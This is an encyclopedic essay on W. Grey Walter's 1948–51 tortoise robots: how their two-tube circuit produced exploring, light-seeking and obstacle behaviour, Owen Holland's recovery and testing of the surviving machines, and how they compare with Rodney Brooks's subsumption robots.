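# W. Grey Walter's legacy in behaviour-based robotics and artificial life

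## How Grey Walter's tortoises worked

The tortoises were small three-wheeled robots that the neurophysiologist William Grey Walter (1910–1977) built in Bristol, England, from 1948 onwards. Each had one light sensor, a touch-sensitive shell and a control circuit with two vacuum tubes. It wandered about a room, approached lamps, turned away from them at close range and worked its way round furniture. Walter gave the design a mock-zoological name, *Machina speculatrix*. Decades later, roboticists and historians came to see the machines as forerunners of behaviour-based robotics and artificial life. In behaviour-based robotics, engineers build a robot's control from simple links between sensing and action that run in parallel, without a central model of the world. Artificial life is the study of life by building systems that behave like living things.

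Walter built robots as a sideline to his work at the Burden Neurological Institute in Bristol, where he directed physiology from 1939. There he studied the brain's electrical rhythms and designed instruments to record them. He made the first two tortoises, Elmer and Elsie, at home with his wife Vivian's help, between Easter 1948 and Christmas 1949 according to the University of the West of England's *The Grey Walter Online Archive*. These two needed frequent attention, and in 1951 his technician, W. J. "Bunny" Warren, built six sturdier ones to much the same design.

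### The hypothesis

Walter put the number of cells in the human brain at ten thousand million, and he saw no practical way to build a working model with that many parts. Holland recounts in *The first biologically inspired robots* (2003) that Walter instead asked whether complex behaviour might depend less on how many cells a brain has than on how richly they are connected. This idea was practical to test because an experimenter could start with two or three elements.

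He started on paper with two, A and B, each of which produces its own type of behaviour when active. If no link joins them there are four possibilities: neither is active, A alone is active, B alone is active, or both are active independently and the two behaviours mix. Links add three more. A may drive B, so that B's behaviour appears but under A's control; B may drive A; or each may drive the other, in which case behaviour alternates between the two types. Walter wrote the seven modes as

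O, A, B, A+B, A→B, A←B, A↔B

and pointed out that an observer could identify the first four just by watching. To identify the last three, the observer would have to interfere with the system and find out which element was driving which.

For 1,000 elements, Walter put the number of possible ways of connecting them at about 10^300,000. A short count gives a figure of that size. Each element can send a link to any of the other 999, so there are 1,000 × 999 = 999,000 possible one-way links. Each link is either present or absent, and the number of wiring patterns is therefore

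2^(1000×999) = 2^999,000 ≈ 10^300,729.

Walter was presumably counting one-way links, like the arrows in his two-element scheme, because links without direction would be half as numerous and give a total of only about 10^150,000. With two elements, the same formula gives 2^2 = 4 patterns: no link, a link one way, a link the other way, and both.

The huge number is a count of possible wirings, though, and different wirings may produce the same behaviour. Walter supposed that they could be made to behave differently, and he allowed that many millions of the patterns would be useless or fatal to their owner. The tortoise tested the idea with only two elements. If two could produce varied, lifelike behaviour, then such behaviour did not require a large number of elements. That would still leave open whether real brains get their complexity in the same way.

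### The parts and the circuit

A vertical spindle at the front of the tortoise carries the photocell at the top and the driving wheel at the bottom. One motor turns the wheel, and a second, the steering motor, rotates the spindle, always in the same direction. Two unpowered wheels trail behind. Because the photocell and driving wheel share a spindle, the cell always points the way the wheel is pulling, and a shroud blocks light from every direction except the cell's front.

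In a 1956 letter, which the Cybernetic Zoo website reproduces in *M. speculatrix*, Walter explained why driving the rear wheels would work less well. A rear-driven model might detect a lamp directly behind it, stop steering, and carry on in a circle away from the lamp. With the driven wheel under the photocell, the model eventually approaches a light from any direction.

The shell hangs on a rubber mount. If something pushes it, or a slope tilts it far enough, a stick touches a surrounding ring and closes a switch. The rest was improvised from what was available in a home workshop. *The Design of M. Speculatrix*, an appendix to Walter's book *The Living Brain* (1953), mentions gears from old clocks and gas meters.

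The control circuit has two stages, each with a vacuum tube that feeds a relay. In the tube, a small voltage on an electrode called the grid controls a much larger current. The relay is a switch that an electromagnet throws when enough current flows through its coil. When a relay is off, it sends power to the steering motor, and when it is on, it sends power to the driving motor. Relay 2 draws this power straight from the 6-volt battery. Relay 1 draws it through the headlamp and a resistor, so on its own it can run a motor at only about half speed.

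The table lists the combinations, using the relay positions that *Grey Walter's Tortoises* (2015) gives for the 1951 machines. The letters are Walter's labels for what he called behaviour patterns.

| Behaviour pattern | Condition | Relay 1 | Relay 2 | Driving motor | Steering motor | Headlamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E, exploring | Dark | On | Off | Half speed | Full speed | Lit |
| P, approaching light | Moderate light | On | On | Full speed | Off | Out |
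| N, avoiding strong light | Strong light | Off | On | Full speed | Half speed | Lit |
| O, dealing with obstacles | Shell displaced | Alternates | Alternates | Half, then full | Full, then half | Lit |

One photocell can produce three different responses to light because its signal reaches the two relays at different strengths. Tube 1 drives tube 2, in the terms of Walter's paper scheme. In the dark, tube 1 passes a large current that holds relay 1 on, and its low output voltage keeps tube 2 almost shut. Moderate light reduces the current in tube 1 too little to release relay 1, but tube 2 amplifies the change again, enough to switch relay 2 on. Strong light reduces the current so much that it releases relay 1 while relay 2 stays on.

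### One run across a room

Operating notes that Walter typed around 1960, and that Holland later found in the institute's archive, explain the tortoise's movements step by step. When a tortoise is switched on in a dark room, with a lamp some way off and out of view, the driving wheel pulls slowly while the spindle turns underneath the photocell, and the robot advances in a series of loops. Walter described the path as a cycloid, the curve that a point on the rim of a rolling wheel traces. The photocell sweeps the whole horizon on every turn. This behaviour, called pattern E, continues indefinitely unless a light is bright enough to affect the cell.

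A capacitor between the two tubes passes sudden changes in the signal at high amplification but blocks steady levels. When the photocell first faces the distant lamp, relay 2 therefore switches on only briefly. Steering stops, the driving motor goes to full speed, and the robot lurches towards the lamp. Then the effect dies away and the spindle starts turning again. On the next sweep the robot is a little nearer and the burst lasts a little longer. A second, direct connection between the tubes carries steady signals, and once the light is strong enough, relay 2 stays on for as long as the photocell faces the lamp. Walter compared this with living systems, which commonly adapt to moderate changes in a stimulus but respond steadily to an intense one.

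Even then the robot rarely runs straight. The steering motor leaves the wheel at whatever angle it had when the motor stopped. Unless the wheel points straight ahead, the robot gradually curves away until the photocell loses the lamp, relay 2 switches off and scanning resumes. Because the spindle turns in only one direction, it may need almost a full rotation to find the lamp again. Walter conceded that this often looks clumsy, but each interruption leaves the body pointing more directly at the lamp than before, so the aiming error shrinks as the robot approaches. This repeated correction makes pattern P an example of negative feedback, in which a system acts to reduce its own error.

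As the robot approaches the lamp, the light reaching it increases with the inverse square of the distance. In Walter's example, a lamp just bright enough to operate relay 2 at four feet appears (4/2)² = 4 times as bright at two feet. Eventually the light is strong enough to release relay 1, and pattern N begins. The steering motor restarts at half speed while the driving motor stays at full speed, and the robot swerves away. Once it has turned far enough to lose the light, it resumes scanning, finds the lamp and approaches again. Walter intended the robot to hover around the lamp at a distance, seeking, in his words, "an optimum light, not a maximum".

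When the tortoise hits a stool, its shell shifts and closes the switch, which connects the output of tube 2 back to the grid of tube 1 through a capacitor. Tube 1 already drives tube 2, so the two tubes now drive each other and the amplifier becomes an oscillator. This is the last of Walter's seven modes, A↔B, and the behaviour alternates as his scheme predicted. About once a second, the relays swap between the settings for darkness and those for strong light. Walter chose the timing so that the robot spends roughly one-third of each cycle steering hard and pushing gently, and the rest pushing hard and steering gently. It butts, turns and recoils until it slides round the obstacle, pushes it aside or swivels away from it. A steep slope has the same effect because it also displaces the shell.

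During all this the robot does not steer by light, however bright the lamp, because a circuit that is oscillating cannot also amplify the signal from the photocell. Walter called one behaviour pattern *prepotent* over another if it overrides the other while both are triggered, and pattern O is prepotent over P and N. This priority arises because all the patterns use the same two tubes, without an extra component to choose between them. Light still has a minor effect. According to Walter's 1953 appendix, the oscillation runs faster when the photocell is lit, so the robot's movements are more hurried near a lamp than in the dark. His operating notes omit this effect and describe the amplifiers as blind to the outside.

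When the shell swings free, the circuit completes one more oscillation, which helps to carry the robot clear, and then the response to light returns. Pattern O interrupts the approach to the lamp but also makes it possible by getting the robot past the obstacle. Walter noted that in a room with many light, low objects, the tortoise pushes them about as it goes and sometimes leaves them neatly against the wall, as if it had been tidying. Researchers now call such behaviour emergent because no single part was built to produce it and it arises from the parts interacting with each other and their surroundings.

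### Two lamps, a low battery and a mirror

Walter was especially interested in how a tortoise would behave when placed at an equal distance from two equal lamps. Philosophers know the problem as Buridan's ass, which starves between two identical piles of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. A machine with a pair of fixed light sensors could have a similar problem. Walter said that the "moth", a light-seeking machine by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener, would pass midway between two targets and miss both. The tortoise avoids this because its single rotating photocell cannot face both lamps at once. It detects one before the other, which breaks the symmetry.

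In a talk from the mid-1950s, which *M. speculatrix* quotes, Walter said that the tortoise goes first to whichever lamp it sees first. His later operating notes add that its choice also depends on the angle of the spindle relative to the body at the moment of sighting. When the tortoise gets close to one lamp, the light becomes too strong and it veers off, and it may then pick up the other. Walter called this free will "in the sense of unpredictability", while accepting that the mechanism was fully deterministic. The demonstration supports only the fairly narrow point that a machine needs no special faculty of choice to avoid getting stuck between equal options. Walter also noted that two photocells would have made the tortoise a better guided missile, since it would hold its course more closely, but a worse animal, because it would no longer search.

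The recharging scheme relied on a defect in the amplifier, which lost gain as the battery ran down, so a lamp that would normally trigger pattern N could no longer do so. Walter put a 20-watt lamp and a charger in a hutch. A freshly charged tortoise would approach the hutch and turn away from the glare, but a run-down one would keep going and enter. Contacts inside would then cut off its motors until the battery was full, after which the lamp would repel it again. K. H. Fletcher, in a 1951 article that *Grey Walter's Tortoises* reprints in part, said instead that a weak battery could not supply enough current to run the steering motor, which would have the same effect. It is less clear whether the scheme worked in practice. Holland found no record of a tortoise completing the whole cycle, and Walter expected that most of them, left alone, would run out of power somewhere else.

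The tortoises' behaviour at a mirror was an accident. Walter had fitted the headlamp to show when the steering motor was running. If a tortoise faces a mirror while scanning, the reflection of its headlamp reaches the photocell and switches on relay 2, which stops the steering and turns off the headlamp. Without the reflection, relay 2 switches off, and the steering and headlamp come back on. As this repeats, the robot flickers and jigs in front of the mirror. Two tortoises that meet face to face affect each other similarly, since each turns off its own lamp when it detects the other's. Walter admitted in the talk that the effect had surprised him, although he should have been able to predict it.

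Walter wrote in *The Living Brain* that if an animal behaved like this, an observer might accept it as evidence of some degree of self-awareness. His stronger argument was that the dance occurs only when the robot responds to its own light, so that the environment forms part of the feedback loop. This does distinguish a reflection from an ordinary lamp, but the loop runs through a bulb, a mirror and a relay, and the circuit doesn't need to contain any representation of the robot itself. *Self-recognition and the Mirror Dance*, another page on the Cybernetic Zoo site, reports that staff at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory could not get a satisfactory version of the dance from their replica tortoises.

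### Learning, and the question of legacy

The tortoises could not learn, so Walter designed CORA, the Conditioned Reflex Analogue, a bench-top circuit modelled on Ivan Pavlov's experiments with dogs. After repeated pairings of two stimuli, it came to respond to the first alone. Boden's *Grey Walter’s Anticipatory Tortoises* reports that Walter also connected CORA to the circuitry of a moving tortoise, so that the tortoise could learn to approach at the sound of a whistle, but CORA never attracted as much attention as the tortoises did.

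Later writers disagree about the tortoises' significance. Holland, a roboticist who restored one of the 1951 machines, calls them the first behaviour-based robots and considers them still ahead of much modern work. Rodney Brooks, whose robots made the behaviour-based approach prominent in the 1980s, considers them capable machines limited by vacuum-tube technology and the lack of a method for breaking behaviour down into parts. Boden, a historian of cognitive science, thinks they anticipated a great deal of later work but had much less immediate influence.

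Someone who anticipates an idea has it earlier, but influences a later person only if that person takes the idea from them. Similar designs alone cannot establish influence, because two people may solve the same problem in the same way. In 1956, for example, a correspondent in Australia sent Walter a sketch of a small automaton that, like the tortoises, scanned through a full circle and stopped scanning when it detected a light. Walter replied that, as far as he could gather, the ideas were "quite independent of mine in detail but seem essentially convergent".

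## Owen Holland's recovery of the tortoises and his case for Walter

For decades it was hard to judge what the tortoises had really done. Walter's articles and book described their behaviour, but Holland argues that these alone were not enough to work out exactly how the machine produced each behaviour. Most histories of robotics passed over the tortoises as curiosities. In 1995 Holland, then at the University of the West of England (UWE) in Bristol, tracked down one of the 1951 machines. He and his colleagues got it running and built two copies. Papers, photographs and a film also came to light, and Holland used them to check many of Walter's claims.

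### What happened to the eight machines

Walter and Warren built eight tortoises between them, and two survive. The table's information on the six from 1951 comes from *Grey Walter's Tortoises*, and its information on Elmer and Elsie comes from the University of the West of England.

| Machine | Later history | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Elmer and Elsie | No sightings after 1951 | Probably scrapped |
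| Two from 1951 with opaque shells | Festival of Britain, then Dr Wes Clutterbuck, who took them to Australia | Burned in a fire |
| No. 5, with a transparent shell | Festival of Britain, then Clutterbuck, then the Smithsonian Institution | Survives |
| One from 1951 | Science Materials Center in the United States, from 1960; converted to transistors | Missing |
| One from 1951 | An IBM exhibition by the designer Charles Eames, 1971–75 | Missing |
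| No. 6 | Walter, then his son Nicolas, then UWE | Survives |

Some parts of Elmer and Elsie may have gone into the 1951 batch, and their names certainly carried over. Two of Warren's new machines, which were sturdier than the originals, ran about in a pen at the Festival's science exhibition at the Science Museum in London, and *Tortoises and Turing* (Nahum, 2021) still calls them Elsie and Elmer. Nahum recounts that the mathematician Alan Turing went to see them with friends in August 1951 and found them rather unresponsive. One of the friends, Robin Gandy, joked that Elmer seemed to have general paralysis of the insane.

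### From a cellar to the Science Museum

No. 6 was Walter's personal tortoise. It carries a small spanner, apparently for adjusting the relay contacts, and it appears in the 1972 documentary *Future Shock*. After Walter's death in 1977 it presumably passed to Nicolas, who kept it in his cellar.

According to *Grey Walter's Festival of Britain Tortoise #6* (2015), Brunel University borrowed the tortoise in 1985 for an exhibition on Walter and decided to repair it. Someone there replaced the lead-acid battery and its shelf with a plastic holder for four D-cells. An aluminium shelf with five 9-volt batteries seems to have replaced the holder for the high-voltage battery. Wired in series, the D-cells would supply 6 volts for the motors and the 9-volt batteries 45 volts for the tubes, so the circuit could work as before. The tortoise went back to Brunel after the exhibition. A few years later,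 Nicolas heard that the university was about to throw it away, so he rescued it and returned it to the cellar.

Holland began looking for surviving tortoises in the 1990s. In 1995 he got a ten-year-old telephone number for Nicolas and went to see him. The tortoise was packed inside a hutch. Nicolas let UWE have it, as a gift or possibly a loan, on condition that researchers could use it.

No. 6 needed only one new capacitor and fresh batteries to work, and it ran in a final demonstration at the Burden Neurological Institute in March 1995. The University of the West of England team left Brunel's battery holder in place rather than replace it with a copy of the original.

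Sources disagree about where No. 6 went next. According to the University of Bristol's 2008 web page *Grey Walter and his tortoises*, the roboticist Alan Winfield was looking after the original at UWE while the Science Museum showed a replica. The museum's machine is evidence against this. David Buckley and Reuben Hoggett examined it in the basement there in May 2009. Buckley's set of photographs (2015), also titled *Grey Walter's Festival of Britain Tortoise #6*, shows the number 6 stamped on the chassis and the battery holders from 1985. A replica would have no reason to carry Brunel's alterations. Holland also placed the original in the Science Museum, in a paper he finished in June 2002.

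The confusion may be about ownership. Winfield told Buckley that the tortoise still belongs to UWE and is in the museum on permanent loan, so he could have been responsible for a machine on show in London. The Science Museum Group's catalogue entry, *Cybernetic tortoise, developed to help with studies on brain function*, also credits UWE.

Buckley noticed during the examination that the front wheel and photocell pointed backwards. Someone had then put the photocell's shroud on back to front, so it seemed to face forwards. The visitors and museum staff corrected the steering by hand.

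The Science Museum Group now lists No. 6 as on display in the Making the Modern World gallery. It also owns a hutch from 1951–52, which came from Owen Holland and has no display location in the catalogue. No. 5 belongs to the Smithsonian. Persing (2001) reports in *Owen Holland Talk* that it was on show at the MIT Museum in March 2001, and Holland describes it as on loan there.

### Ninja and Amy

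No. 6 was too fragile for long experiments, so UWE decided to build copies of it. Copying Elmer or Elsie would have been much harder, because little more than a couple of photographs showed how Walter had built them. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* names Ian Horsfield as the builder. Warren, who still worked at the Burden Institute, supplied records and spare parts from his workshop.

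The two replicas, Ninja and Amy, combine old and new parts. Some of the vacuum tubes date from the 1950s, and both transparent shells are originals. Warren had been using some of the shells in his garden as cloches (covers for young plants), and Amy's still has the ventilation holes. Most other parts are reproductions. The motors are modern because the originals had needed extensive modification even in 1951 and constant maintenance after that.

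Holland dates the replicas to 1996, but the University of the West of England dates the work to between May and July 1995. The earlier date is probably right, since the team showed both machines at the European Conference on Artificial Life in Granada, Spain, in 1995. Holland also ran one at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in March 2001. The University of Bristol also reports an appearance at the Millennium Dome in London. However, *Grey Walter's Tortoises* lists a separate group of look-alikes that performed at a millennium event in 2000, so it is unclear which machines appeared at the Dome.

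### The Burden archive

The institute's files contained relatively little about the tortoises, but Holland found some very useful material, including the circuit diagram for the 1951 batch, with the type and value of each component. The diagram in *The Living Brain* was harder to follow, and Walter had described it as only one of many possible arrangements. The book has another weakness as a source. Nicolas Walter wrote in 1990 that his grandfather, a journalist, had written both of Grey Walter's books from notes and conversations. Holland suggests this may be why so much of the language is more literary than scientific.

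The most important find was the typescript of Walter's operating notes, *Machina Speculatrix – Notes on Operation*. Holland dates it to around 1960. The text supports this, since it places the first "artificial animal" about 12 years earlier, and Walter began work in 1948. Walter handwrote a request on the front page for the document to be returned to him. The notes are for someone who has just unpacked a tortoise and wants to set it up for a demonstration. One of the missing machines went to the United States in 1960, so Walter may have written the notes to go with it, although they do not name a recipient. The text breaks off where the discussion of the mirror begins. Holland published a long excerpt in 1996 and the full text in 2003.

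The Burden papers have since gone to the Science Museum. Its catalogue has 118 documents under Walter's name, according to the Science Museum Group.

### Checking the claims against photographs and film

The archive also held a set of time-exposure photographs from Walter's house, probably from late 1949 or early 1950. Each tortoise carried a lighted candle on its back, so the film recorded its path. A typescript titled *Accomplishments of an Artefact* describes several of these photographs and gives each one a heading, such as "Free-will" or "Recognition of self". It mentions *The Living Brain*, so it dates from 1953 or later, and Holland cannot be certain that Walter wrote it. Holland compared the headings with what the traces show.

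The pictures are good evidence of homing on a light. In two of them, Elsie starts from opposite sides of the hutch and gets inside both times. The two paths have different shapes, as one would expect from a photocell that rotates in only one direction. In another photograph, which shows both tortoises, Elsie's headlamp has left a faint looping trace beside the candle's heavy zigzag. This is exploration (pattern E), which alternates with long, fairly straight runs towards the hutch (pattern P).

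Unfortunately, the candles used to record the paths were also bright enough to attract the tortoises. One caption describes Elsie responding to the reflection of its own candle in a polished fire-screen and "chasing its tail". The caption to the photograph of Elmer and Elsie together describes a minuet in which the robots respond to each other's headlamps, but Holland thinks the candles probably caused at least part of this.

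The candle is a bigger problem in the mirror photograph. The mirror dance depends on a lamp that goes out when the robot detects it, and a candle stays lit. The trace also looks wrong, because it moves regularly back and forth, whereas the drawing in Walter's 1950 *Scientific American* article shows a far more irregular path. Holland thinks Elsie repeatedly approached the reflected light, bumped into the mirror and backed off. The photograph does not record a real mirror dance, though one may have taken place on other occasions.

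Avoidance of strong light (pattern N) is hard to confirm for a different reason. The robot can stop approaching a lamp because it has drifted off its aim, which restarts exploration. It can also stop because the light has become too strong, so that pattern N turns the photocell away from the lamp and exploration begins almost at once. The candle trace looks the same in both cases, so when Elsie circles a lamp, she may be avoiding excessive light, as Walter claimed, or simply failing to reach the lamp.

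In two other photographs, Elsie circles a candle that should have been too dim to repel her, and Holland suspects that she was bumping into its support. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* seems to reproduce the one that also shows an obstacle. It says that attraction and repulsion together carried the robot around the light, but Holland's analysis makes this doubtful.

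The evidence on obstacles is better but still incomplete. Elsie moves back and forth four or five times at the obstacle, gets round it and reaches the candle. This is consistent with Walter's claim that a tortoise ignores light while it deals with an obstacle, but does not prove it, because some of the forward movements could have been brief attempts to approach the candle. The trace also does not show the short "memory" of the obstacle that Walter described. In the test with two equal candles, Elsie goes to the left one and then the right one, as he said a tortoise would. But during the second half of her run between them, no light seems to be in the right place to attract her.

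The photographs do not supply the missing evidence of recharging. Those of the hutch show only a tortoise going in, and their captions describe only "simple goal-seeking". Holland reports that the lamp set the first hutch on fire and that its replacement had a lamp but never a charger. The museum's hutch is probably this replacement, since the Science Museum Group's *Hutch, with internal light bulb to house a cybernetic tortoise* mentions a bulb but no charging equipment.

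Film of Elmer and Elsie took longer to find. The UWE team had none when they wrote their project page, but Holland was showing film from the period by 2001. The only known footage of the first two tortoises is a BBC newsreel from 1950, in which the commentator says Elsie runs home to her kennel when her batteries begin to fail. Holland's analysis found that one tortoise's response to obstacles was not working and that part of the film runs at double speed. In the last scene Elsie goes straight into the hutch, almost certainly because someone had disabled her steering. The film shows that both machines moved about and were unreliable, but it is poor evidence that they could recharge themselves.

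### What the replicas can and cannot settle

The University of the West of England team were "quite sure" that the replicas Ninja and Amy accurately reproduce the original behaviour. The replicas are good evidence about the design because they can show, without relying on Walter's word, that a two-tube circuit is enough to make a robot explore, home on a lamp and work its way round a chair. An experimenter could also monitor the relays while a replica circles a lamp to tell whether it is avoiding strong light or exploring normally, a question the photographs leave open.

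The replicas are weaker evidence about what happened in Walter's house in 1949. Ninja and Amy are copies of a 1951 machine that differed in some details from Elsie, and their modern motors may change how fast they drive and turn. Buckley adds that both No. 6 and the replicas are very sensitive to the adjustment of the relay contacts. It is therefore hard to interpret the replicas' failure to produce a satisfactory mirror dance. Walter may have exaggerated the dance, or it may need a combination of settings that the replicas did not have. A successful dance would have shown that the effect was possible, but not that Elsie performed it.

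### Holland's case in print

Holland set out his case in two papers in 2003. The longer one, *Exploration and high adventure: the legacy of Grey Walter*, is 37 pages long and appeared in the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A*. It grew out of an August 2002 workshop in Bristol on Walter's legacy. French (2002) circulated the call for papers, naming Holland, Brooks and Braitenberg among the invited speakers and promising a special issue for the best contributions. Robert Damper, who chaired the organising committee, introduced that issue in *Preface (to Theme Issue on Biologically Inspired Robotics)* (2003), and Holland's paper directly follows the preface. The shorter paper, *The first biologically inspired robots*, appeared in *Robotica* and contains the analysis of the photographs and newsreel discussed above.

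The page references in KubeDojo's *The Analog Bottleneck* indicate that in the longer paper Holland draws on Walter's publications, the Burden archive's diagrams and the operating notes. He also presents the tortoises as a small part of Walter's career, accounting for one chapter of a book and a handful of the 174 publications in the institute's bibliography. He quotes Walter's three conditions for a good model of a living process: several features of the process must already be known, the model must have the absolute minimum of parts needed to reproduce them, and it must then reproduce other features, either as predictions or as unexpected combinations.

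The mirror dance matters so much because of the third condition. It surprised even Walter, so it would be a very good example of an unexpected result, but it is among the least well documented of his claims. The operating notes describe the tidying of small objects, which would also meet the condition, but none of the surviving photographs that Holland discusses shows it.

Holland also places Walter in a British tradition of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals, that began before Norbert Wiener's book *Cybernetics* (1948). Walter traced the idea of the tortoise to a wartime conversation with the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who had come to use the institute's automatic analyser on air gunners' aiming errors. They discussed goal-seeking missiles and scanning, and Walter later combined goal-seeking and scanning in one machine. In 1949 the neurologist John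 Bates founded the Ratio Club, a London dining club for people "who had Wiener's ideas before Wiener's book appeared". He had hoped for about fifteen members and found twenty, including Walter and Turing.

This is reasonable evidence that Walter did not get the idea from Wiener's book. It is less conclusive that he did not get it from Wiener himself, because the account of the conversation with Craik comes from *The Living Brain*, written several years later, and Walter had met Wiener by early 1947. In a letter that June, Walter said he found Wiener's views "somewhat difficult to absorb" and thought Wiener's circle was working on much the same lines as Craik, but with less sparkle. Holland quotes the letter in both papers. *W. Grey Walter and Norbert Wiener*, a page on the Cybernetic Zoo site, objects that it gives a misleading impression of Walter's attitude to Wiener.

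In the *Robotica* paper, Holland argues that the tortoises were the first biologically inspired robots, because a physiologist built them to test a hypothesis about the nervous system. He also calls them the first behaviour-based robots and credits them with the first use of emergence in robotics. He concedes that Walter over-interpreted some of what he saw, but maintains that much of the surviving evidence proves the tortoises "performed in line with Walter's descriptions".

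By his own analysis, that holds for exploring and for homing on a light, and fairly well for getting round obstacles, but not for the mirror dance, recharging or avoiding strong light. These gaps do little to weaken the claim about behaviour-based design, which rests mainly on how the circuit links sensing to action. The surviving machine, the diagram and the operating notes document that link well. Other writers have since adopted the claim. *The possible in the Life and Work of William Grey Walter* (Barrett, 2022), an encyclopedia entry that cites Holland's longer paper, calls the tortoises the first example of behaviour-based robotics.

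## Rodney Brooks and behaviour-based robotics

Holland calls the tortoises the first behaviour-based robots, applying a label from the 1980s to machines from the 1940s. The label originally described robots such as those Rodney Brooks, an Australian computer scientist, built with his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from the mid-1980s. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) explains that people called the approach behaviour-based because each part of the control system tends to produce behaviour directly. Whether the label fits the tortoises therefore depends on how the parts of their control systems compare with those of Brooks's robots.

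### What Brooks rejected

Earlier mobile robots mostly worked in a cycle that Brooks calls sense-model-plan-act. Sensors collect data, a computer builds a model of the surroundings from the data, a planning program uses the model to work out a series of actions, and the robot carries them out. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) describes a similar division into sensing, planning and execution as the dominant view in artificial intelligence when Brooks began.

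The best-known example was Shakey, which the Stanford Research Institute developed around 1970. In *New Approaches to Robotics*, Brooks describes how it worked. An operator typed a goal on a teletype. Shakey's television camera sent pictures to a separate computer, which described what they showed and added the descriptions to a model written in symbolic logic. A planning program called STRIPS then searched for a sequence of actions that would reach the goal, and other software broke the actions down into movements the robot could make.

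Shakey's designers had to simplify its world to make this possible. Its rooms contained little except large blocks and wedges, whose faces were different colours so that the computer could find their edges. Dark skirting boards marked where the pale floor met the walls, which helped the computer locate corners and correct its estimate of the robot's position. On robots of this kind, one cycle often took one to five minutes or longer, and a plan could be out of date before the robot finished carrying it out. In some experiments a person secretly moved a block, and Shakey did not detect the move, although it might later register that the block was somewhere else.

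Brooks objected that most of the computing time went into perception and modelling, and that nobody had managed to extend these robots to constantly changing surroundings. Although he was promoting a rival method, he acknowledged that, twenty years after Shakey, no mobile robot working in a more ordinary setting, such as an office, had matched everything it could do. This criticism of the older tradition also applied to his own robots.

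### Building a robot in layers

Brooks proposed dividing a robot's control system by behaviour instead of by stage of processing. In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986), he listed eight levels of competence, starting with avoiding objects, wandering and exploring. Later levels included building maps and reasoning about how objects behave. An engineer builds and debugs a complete control system for the first level and never alters it. The engineer then adds a second layer, which can read signals inside the first and replace some of them with its own. Brooks called this a subsumption architecture because higher layers can subsume, or take over, the roles of lower ones.

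Each layer consists of small modules. Each module is a finite state machine, which is always in one of a fixed number of states and changes state when a message arrives or a timer runs out. Sixteen states were more than enough for any module Brooks had written. The modules send each other short messages along fixed connections, with no shared memory or central controller. A new message overwrites an unread one, so messages often get lost.

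One module can override another by inhibition, in which a signal briefly blocks the module's output, or by suppression, in which a signal replaces the module's usual input. By the time of *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990), each such signal lasted two clock ticks, or 0.08 seconds on most of Brooks's robots. A higher layer had to keep sending messages to stay in control, and if it stopped, the lower layer took over again almost at once.

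Allen, the first robot to use the scheme, was about 17 inches across and 30 inches tall and had a ring of twelve sonar sensors. A separate computer did most of its processing and communicated with it by radio, whereas the tortoises carried their whole control systems on board.

| Layer | Main modules | What it adds | How it overrides other modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, avoiding | Sonar, Collide, Feelforce, Runaway, Turn, Forward | Retreats from nearby objects and halts before a collision | Collide halts forward motion |
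| 1, wandering | Wander, Avoid | Chooses a new heading about every ten seconds and adjusts it to miss obstacles | Avoid suppresses commands from Runaway |
| 2, exploring | Whenlook, Look, Pathplan, Integrate | Chooses a distant place and heads for it | Whenlook inhibits wandering; Pathplan suppresses headings from Wander |

### An obstacle on the way to a goal

When Allen has been idle for a few seconds, the Whenlook module inhibits Wander, which keeps the robot still while it looks for somewhere to go. Brooks intended to find open corridors with a pair of cameras, but the vision software was unfinished, so he used sonar, which usually selected the most distant point in the room. Pathplan stores this goal as an angle and a distance and starts sending headings to Avoid.

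A person then steps into the robot's path. The Sonar module registers the echo, and Feelforce treats every echo as a force pushing the robot away, which weakens with the square of the distance. Avoid adds these forces to the pull of the goal:

direction of travel = **h** − Σ k**u**ᵢ/rᵢ²

Here **h** is the pull towards the goal, **u**ᵢ is the direction of the i-th echo, rᵢ is its distance and k sets the strength of the push. An object one metre away therefore pushes four times as hard as one at two metres. The resulting heading points roughly towards the goal but passes to one side of the person.

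Runaway, in the lowest layer, receives the same forces and may send a command to retreat. The heading from Avoid suppresses this command before it reaches the Turn module. If the person is directly in front of the robot as it moves forward, Collide still stops the robot, because the upper layers have no connection that blocks the halt signal.

Meanwhile, Integrate uses readings from the wheels to track how far the robot has moved. Pathplan can correct the heading after any detour using only this information. The force disappears once the robot has passed the person, and Allen continues towards the goal. When the wheel readings indicate that it is close enough, Pathplan stops sending headings and wandering resumes. The robot's estimated position may not be exact, because the wheels can slip.

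In laboratory runs, Allen got around people who walked in front of it and reached its original goal, even when it had to squeeze between closely spaced obstacles. It could get stuck when a sonar error placed the goal behind a wall, because the pull of the goal and the push of the wall nearly cancelled out and Avoid sent no command. After a few seconds, Whenlook would detect that the robot was idle and start a search for a new goal, which was enough to free the robot without a special routine for walls.

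### How close is the tortoise to subsumption?

The tortoise faced a similar problem when a stool stood between it and a lamp. In Walter's terms, pattern O (dealing with obstacles) was prepotent over pattern P (approaching light), so it overrode the approach until the shell swung free. Boden calls this analysis equivalent to the one behind subsumption. The comparison is partly fair, because neither robot needs a plan of the room to get past an obstacle, both have several responses that can conflict, and the detour ends up helping each robot reach its goal.

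Brooks's robots did not entirely lack a world model. Allen's Sonar module produces a simple map of the obstacles around the robot, and in 1986 Brooks also considered map making of "crucial importance" and gave it its own level. He was rejecting a central model that all the information had to pass through before the robot could act. A later robot, Toto, built maps but stored them as a network in which each landmark had its own active behaviour with links to its neighbours. The tortoise had no map at all, so it was the more extreme design on this point.

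The two robots also settle conflicts differently. In the tortoise, dealing with the obstacle completely replaces approaching the lamp. Allen can do both at once, because Avoid combines the goal and the obstacles in a single heading. In Allen, the higher layer also suppresses the lower one, whereas in the tortoise the simple reflex overrides the pursuit of the goal. Allen's closest match to the tortoise's pattern O is the halt signal from Collide.

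Brooks has described his design in a way that makes it sound more like Walter's. In an interview with Kathryn Jackson for *Times Higher Education*, he said that the second layer sought a target, but that if there was an obstacle "the lower-level system took priority". This is a reasonable summary of what an observer would see, but it leaves out that a higher layer suppressed Runaway.

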